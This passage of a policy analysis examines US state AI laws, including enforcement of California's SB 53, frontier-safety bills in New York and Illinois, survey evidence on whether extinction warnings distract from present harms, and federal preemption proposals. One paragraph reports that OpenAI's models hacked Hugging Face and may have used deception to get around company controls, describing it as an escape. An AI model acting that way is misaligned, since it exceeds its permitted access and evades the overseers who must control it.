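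*Null Compliance* notes that in 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled the first case of bias by hiring software, against a company whose system automatically rejected all older applicants. An age limit written into software is among the easiest forms of discrimination to prove. Proving bias in a tool that only tends to give older people lower scores would take far more work, because the investigator would need the employer's data and a statistician.

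In the best-known health case, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton settled in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. He alleged that the company had made misleading claims about how rarely the software made errors. Pieces paid no fine but agreed to tell hospitals more about the software's limits. The case needed no law on medical AI because the law against deceptive advertising covers software as it does other products.

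These cases count as enforcement against uses of AI, but none was brought under an AI statute. Counting only fines under laws like Local Law 144 therefore misses some application-level enforcement. Older laws have a serious weakness, because they don't require that applicants be told software was involved, so investigators have to discover the problem some other way. A newer law that requires notices or audits could give them a place to start.

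### SB 53's first year

The public can see very little of how California has enforced SB 53. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the state keeps developers' incident reports confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish combined, anonymous annual figures until 2027. Until then, the public can't tell how many incidents developers have reported. The attorney general's annual reports, which will cover warnings from developers' employees, are also due from 2027, according to ZwillGen.

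The law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident also keeps the number of reports down. Nobody is known to have died or been injured when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI may not have had to report the hack unless the models also used deception to get around the company's controls. The state's figures might therefore omit an escape that made news around the world.

In February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, publicly alleged that OpenAI had violated it. The group said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework promised for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed this because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods, which it did not think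 this model could do.

The attorney general appears not to have sued over this release or anything else under SB 53. He could be investigating privately, or he may have accepted OpenAI's reading.

SB 53 also took effect six months before the budget year that was to fund the Department of Justice's eight new posts, so existing lawyers would have had to handle any work before then. The law probably pulled few of them off other cases, even though one would expect it to do so in that period, because with no lawsuit and perhaps one serious allegation there was little frontier work.

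It is too early to call this weak enforcement. A large case can take years to prepare. The EU started quickly in August 2026, but only by sending letters asking for information. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws have no enforcement record yet because they do not take effect until January 2027.

### What the dates leave open

New York City provides the clearest evidence on timing, because its department enforced Local Law 144 poorly when no frontier law existed to compete for its capacity. But the department will never have frontier duties, so its record can't show what would happen in an office that enforces both kinds of law. An attorney general's office with many active discrimination cases would have far more enforcement to lose if it took on frontier duties.

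Weak enforcement before a frontier law can also hide the harm the law does later. If an office brings no cases beforehand, its case count can't fall afterward, even if the law takes half its staff. Suppose an office with no hiring cases planned to train three investigators and open ten cases a year, then assigned the three to frontier work. It would have brought no hiring cases before or after the frontier law, but applicants would have lost the ten cases a year it had planned. Such a loss could now occur at New York City's department, though its other new laws are more likely to cause it.

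A frontier law could affect other enforcement work before it takes effect, so its start date is an imperfect dividing line. New York hired its first full-time frontier official three months before its law begins, and lawyers may spend months preparing for a new duty. But early preparation can't explain New York City's record on hiring software, which the department had neglected from the start.

Another problem with counting penalties is that a low number can mean the law succeeded. *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers in New York City stopped using hiring software because of Local Law 144, even though nobody was enforcing it. One company told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. These changes helped applicants who wanted a person to read their CVs, although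 the city collected no penalties.

A random check would help show whether the city has issued few fines because employers comply or because it misses violations. The city could pick 50 employers at random and require each to state which hiring tools it uses and how. Finding one or two that use an unaudited tool would suggest good compliance, while finding 20 would suggest that the city is failing to detect violations. Illinois's yearly audits of frontier developers will provide similar evidence from 2028, because an auditor will examine every large developer whether or not anyone has complained.

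The California attorney general's office is the only enforcer in the table with duties of both kinds. Its duties on automated decisions start a year after those under SB 53, so they provide no baseline from before SB 53. Its discrimination and consumer cases under older laws go back much further. If those cases fell after January 2026 by more than the lawsuits against the federal administration explain, that would be the first real evidence in California that a frontier law had displaced other work.

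## Does concern about catastrophe take political attention from present harms?

Concern about catastrophic risk has probably taken little political attention from laws on hiring, lending and health care. In survey experiments, people who had just read about existential risk were about as worried about bias and job losses as people who hadn't. States did stop passing broad laws against algorithmic discrimination around the time the first frontier laws passed, but this also happened in states without a frontier law. The bigger danger is that Congress could adopt a national frontier standard and override state laws on particular uses of AI in the same bill.

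### Whose attention matters

Legislators' attention affects enforcement most directly, because they approve agencies' funding and can question agency heads at hearings. California's Department of Justice got new positions for SB 53, which the legislature had debated, but apparently none for the privacy rules on automated decisions, which an agency wrote.

The public affects enforcement by voting and by complaining. An applicant who has read about biased hiring software is more likely to wonder whether software turned her down, and so is more likely to complain.

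Advocates write bills, lobby for them and sometimes do part of the enforcer's work, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. If a campaign group moved its only analyst from studying hiring software to studying extinction risk, enforcement could suffer even if no agency lost staff.

### What people think after reading about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a survey recruitment website, in samples balanced for ideology and gender.

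Participants in the three treatment groups read five headlines, each with a few opening lines. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant they would be.

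The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
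| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If stories about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, though only one rise was statistically significant. The other fell by 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly missing significance. Study 3 repeated that question with more people and found no drop. Judging by its unadjusted P value of 0.45, its margin of error is about 0.3 points either way, which rules out a drop as large as Study 2's among its participants. A plain average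 of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if real.

In Study 3, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The experiments added stories about extinction to what people already knew. But newspapers have limited space, so a story about extinction may replace one about a biased loan model, and a comparison with people who read no headlines can't measure the effect of that replacement. The participants also read five headlines once, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage.

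The ratings also did not force a choice. A participant can give two problems nine out of ten each, but a committee chair with time for one more hearing has to pick one bill. That choice also depends on lobbyists, party leaders and the cost of each bill, which a survey does not capture. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention an open question.

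In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a later study of 1,063 respondents, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages make people care about AI. They found that concern rises when a message is about harms close to home, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. They also argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. If they are right, these campaigns are unlikely to have drawn public attention away from present harms, and campaigners on catastrophic risk would have a reason to talk about jobs.

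### Bills and laws since 2024

Application-level bills greatly outnumber frontier bills. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental*, sorted 210 state bills from 2025 that could affect private companies. Bills on frontier and foundation models made up 2.9% of their classification. Bills on high-risk decisions, employment, health and finance together made up 30.5%, about ten times as much. A separate AI safety category, at 5.4%, includes bills on safety testing and whistleblowers, some of which may also concern frontier developers. Even if every bill in that category did, application-level bills would still be more than three times as common.

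Organisations define "AI law" differently, so the figures in the next table can be compared only within a row. The first two rows come from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, and the next two come from New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced | 634 | 1,208 | No comparable count |
| AI laws enacted, MultiState | 99 | 144 | No comparable count |
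| AI laws enacted by 1 July, NYU | No comparable count | 121 (159 by the end of the year) | 109 |
| States with a new AI law by 1 July, NYU | No comparable count | 39 | 29 |
| New frontier safety laws | None | California, New York | Illinois |
| Broad laws on algorithmic discrimination | Colorado | None | Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one |

The last two rows are consistent with frontier laws displacing application-level ones. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues) reports that legislators introduced dozens of "comprehensive" bills on algorithmic discrimination in 2025 and that every one failed. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes a "near total collapse" of protection against such discrimination. Over the same period, the number of states with a frontier law rose from zero to three.

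But the failures were not concentrated in those three states. Virginia's governor vetoed a broad bill in 2025, and Colorado narrowed its own law after a lawsuit. Neither state has a frontier law. California's legislature, by contrast, passed a bill on automated decisions at work in the same session as SB 53.

Brennen and colleagues attribute the change partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which made laws about discrimination a target. They also think the administration's push for a moratorium on state AI laws prompted some Democratic-led states to act, citing New York's RAISE Act as an example. Federal pressure may therefore have weakened laws about discrimination while encouraging frontier safety laws. If so, the decline of the first doesn't show that the second displaced it.

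Legislators also kept passing application-level laws, though narrower ones. Of the 11 state laws that Gluck and colleagues listed as signed by autumn 2025, seven governed particular uses of AI, such as therapy or medical diagnosis, and none was a frontier law. In the first half of 2026, states enacted at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, including in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington. Connecticut and Nebraska regulated algorithmic pricing. None of these laws helps a rejected job applicant, but they show that legislators were still interested in present harms.

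If any subject crowded out the others in 2026, it was companion chatbots. Brennen counted more than 100 bills and 14 new laws on them, but only one frontier bill that had passed a legislature. He suggests that federal policy also encouraged this focus, since the president's December 2025 order named child safety as an area states could keep regulating.

The drop from 39 states to 29 may mean less than it seems. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some states, but Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, and ten of the states without a new law were still in session on 1 July.

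### One bill passed 110 to 0 and another met a veto

Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). California's SB 7 of 2025, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have regulated employers' use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53.

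SB 7 failed because Newsom disliked its breadth. According to HR Dive, he shared the concern of the bill's author but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and considered some of the restrictions too broad. He did not say that California had done enough about AI. The legislature had time to consider SB 53, SB 7 and AB 1018, the broader bill on automated decisions that its author then postponed.

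Its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a new version, SB 947, in February 2026 and said it addressed the governor's objections (MLex's *California senator reintroduces No Robo Bosses Act after last year's veto* (2026)). The new bill no longer covered hiring and promotion but still covered discipline and dismissal. The Senate passed it 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, and Newsom signed it in September.

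An employer in California may not rely on software alone to fire or discipline someone. If it relies "primarily" on software, it must have a person check the decision against other information, such as a manager's evaluation, and give the worker a written notice and the name of someone who can explain the decision, as Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) describes. The duties begin in July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

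SB 947 was one of nine AI bills that unions wanted. Seven became law, and Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. California already had a frontier law by then, and the unions still got most of what they asked for. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that labour leaders had told Newsom the bills would affect their support if he ran for president.

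Illinois offers slightly more support for the idea that frontier bills pass first. SB 315 was part of a package of eight AI bills, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). SCETV's *Illinois lawmakers pass legislation on AI regulation, insurance rates* shows that bills on chatbots in mental health care and on schools' use of AI were still pending when SB 315 passed. But Illinois already had a law on AI in employment, HB 3773, and bills in a package seldom all pass in the same week. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, named medical care and education as subjects for further work.

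### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315

SB 315 may have passed more easily because it binds so few companies, but that was probably not the main reason. Companies resisted earlier frontier bills that also covered only a few developers. OpenAI opposed similar efforts before it endorsed SB 315, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), published by Engine, a group that represents start-ups. Industry opposition also weakened New York's bill.

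The content of the duties explains more. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, which helped shape the bill, said in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that a company could follow its own safety framework in full, satisfy the auditor and still release something dangerous. Jonathan Iwry, a University of Pennsylvania fellow, stressed "how modest many of these requirements still are" in an email to Capitol News Illinois, quoted in *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

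Consistency among state laws gave OpenAI another reason, separate from how many companies the law covers. Its representative told Illinois senators that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could set a "de facto national direction of travel" by aligning their laws. A developer that already has to comply in California and New York loses little when a third state adopts nearly the same rules.

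The number of companies a law covers still matters to legislators. Hardly any Illinois House members have a frontier developer in their district, but all have employers, and Newsom complained about the burden SB 7 would place on "any business". SB 947 shows that a law can cover employers statewide and still pass if its duties are narrow and an organised group wants it badly enough. The health insurance laws are also narrow, since they regulate one industry's decisions about one kind of claim.

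The two developers' support also does not represent the whole industry. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit duty, like NetChoice. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, complains about inconsistent state rules on both frontier models and chatbots and wants a national approach, according to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

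### The dispute among advocates

Timnit Gebru considers warnings of extinction a diversion. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who have worked with her, took a similar view in 2023, arguing that society should focus on the harm AI already does. The critics' most important argument for legislation is that talk of extinction suits technology companies, because a company that expects some regulation would rather have it apply to future models than to the products it sells now.

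The journal Nature agreed with these critics in a 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. By then the White House and Downing Street had discussed existential risk, so the critics were right that the subject had reached senior policymakers with limited time.

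Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of existential risk caused the hype and investment that critics blame on it. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT drew the money and attention, and that fears about existential risk grew as companies developed and deployed AI faster. They concede that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but that concession is about lobbying, which executives can do without mentioning extinction.

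Another reply, made in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, is that concern about one danger of AI makes people more receptive to others. The experiments give this modest support. Ratings of immediate harm rose in Study 1, the only change in those ratings that was clearly statistically significant. Study 3 found a smaller increase that could be due to chance.

There is less evidence on advocates' funding. The California Labor Federation, which sponsored SB 947, relies largely on union dues, which campaigns about extinction don't compete for. A small civil rights group that depends on foundations is more likely to lose money, because a foundation with a fixed AI budget could give its next grant to a catastrophic-risk group instead. But a donor who became interested in AI only because of extinction might otherwise have funded work on pandemics rather than on AI's present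 harms. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to follow individual donors over several years and see what they stopped funding.

The two camps have at least objected to the same bill. When two members of Congress proposed in June 2026 to suspend some state AI laws for three years, unions and consumer advocates attacked the plan, while a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Because their complaints differed, a revised bill could satisfy one camp without the other.

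### A national frontier standard in exchange for state laws

Large developers want one national rule instead of many state ones, and campaigners on catastrophic risk want a regulator with more power than any state has. Congress could satisfy both by setting a national frontier standard and, in return, preempting (overriding) state AI laws. If the preempted laws included those on hiring and lending, job applicants would lose protections in a deal that served other groups.

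If Congress overrode state application-level AI laws, it would harm their enforcement more than a staff shortage would. An attorney general with too few lawyers can still bring the worst cases, but can't bring any under a law that Congress has overridden. Older laws against discrimination and deception might survive, depending on the federal law's wording.

How far the 2026 proposals would do this depends on which state laws they cover.

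| Proposal | Frontier rules | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | A national standard that is "minimally burdensome" for AI companies | Overrides state AI regulation |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Audits of leading developers twice a year | Suspends laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator, evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
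| MONITOR Act | As above, with approval required before an advanced model's release | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | A regulator with power to block dangerous models; government evaluators inside companies | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

The White House framework threatens both frontier and application-level laws. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, reports that the administration defends it by pointing to "woke" laws in Democratic-led states, and gives Colorado's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act as examples. The plan would remove the states' frontier laws along with their application-level laws and set only a weak frontier standard, so it would not sacrifice application-level laws to get a strong one.

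The June draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, looks more like a trade. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Despite its headline, the article describes the suspended state laws as those on AI development, as does GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois frontier laws are the obvious targets. An employer that screens applicants with software it bought isn't developing AI, so New York City's hiring law would probably have stayed in force.

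The boundary would be harder to draw in Colorado, whose act also requires companies that sell decision software to document its limits and intended uses. A vendor could argue that this requirement regulates development. If the vendor won, employers would still owe applicants an explanation but might not have the information to give one. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, so neither the audits nor the suspension took effect.

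By December, the main proposals had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three bills, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, that would each set up a frontier regulator in the Commerce Department without overriding stronger state laws. None has become law, and the sponsors might still accept preemption in return for votes, particularly from members who share the trade groups' concern about inconsistent state rules.

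Creating a federal regulator without preempting state laws could save the states some work. California can already accept equivalent federal incident reporting, and if other states did the same, developers might file one federal report instead of several state ones. But the regulator would also compete with New York's new offices for security engineers and lawyers who understand frontier models.
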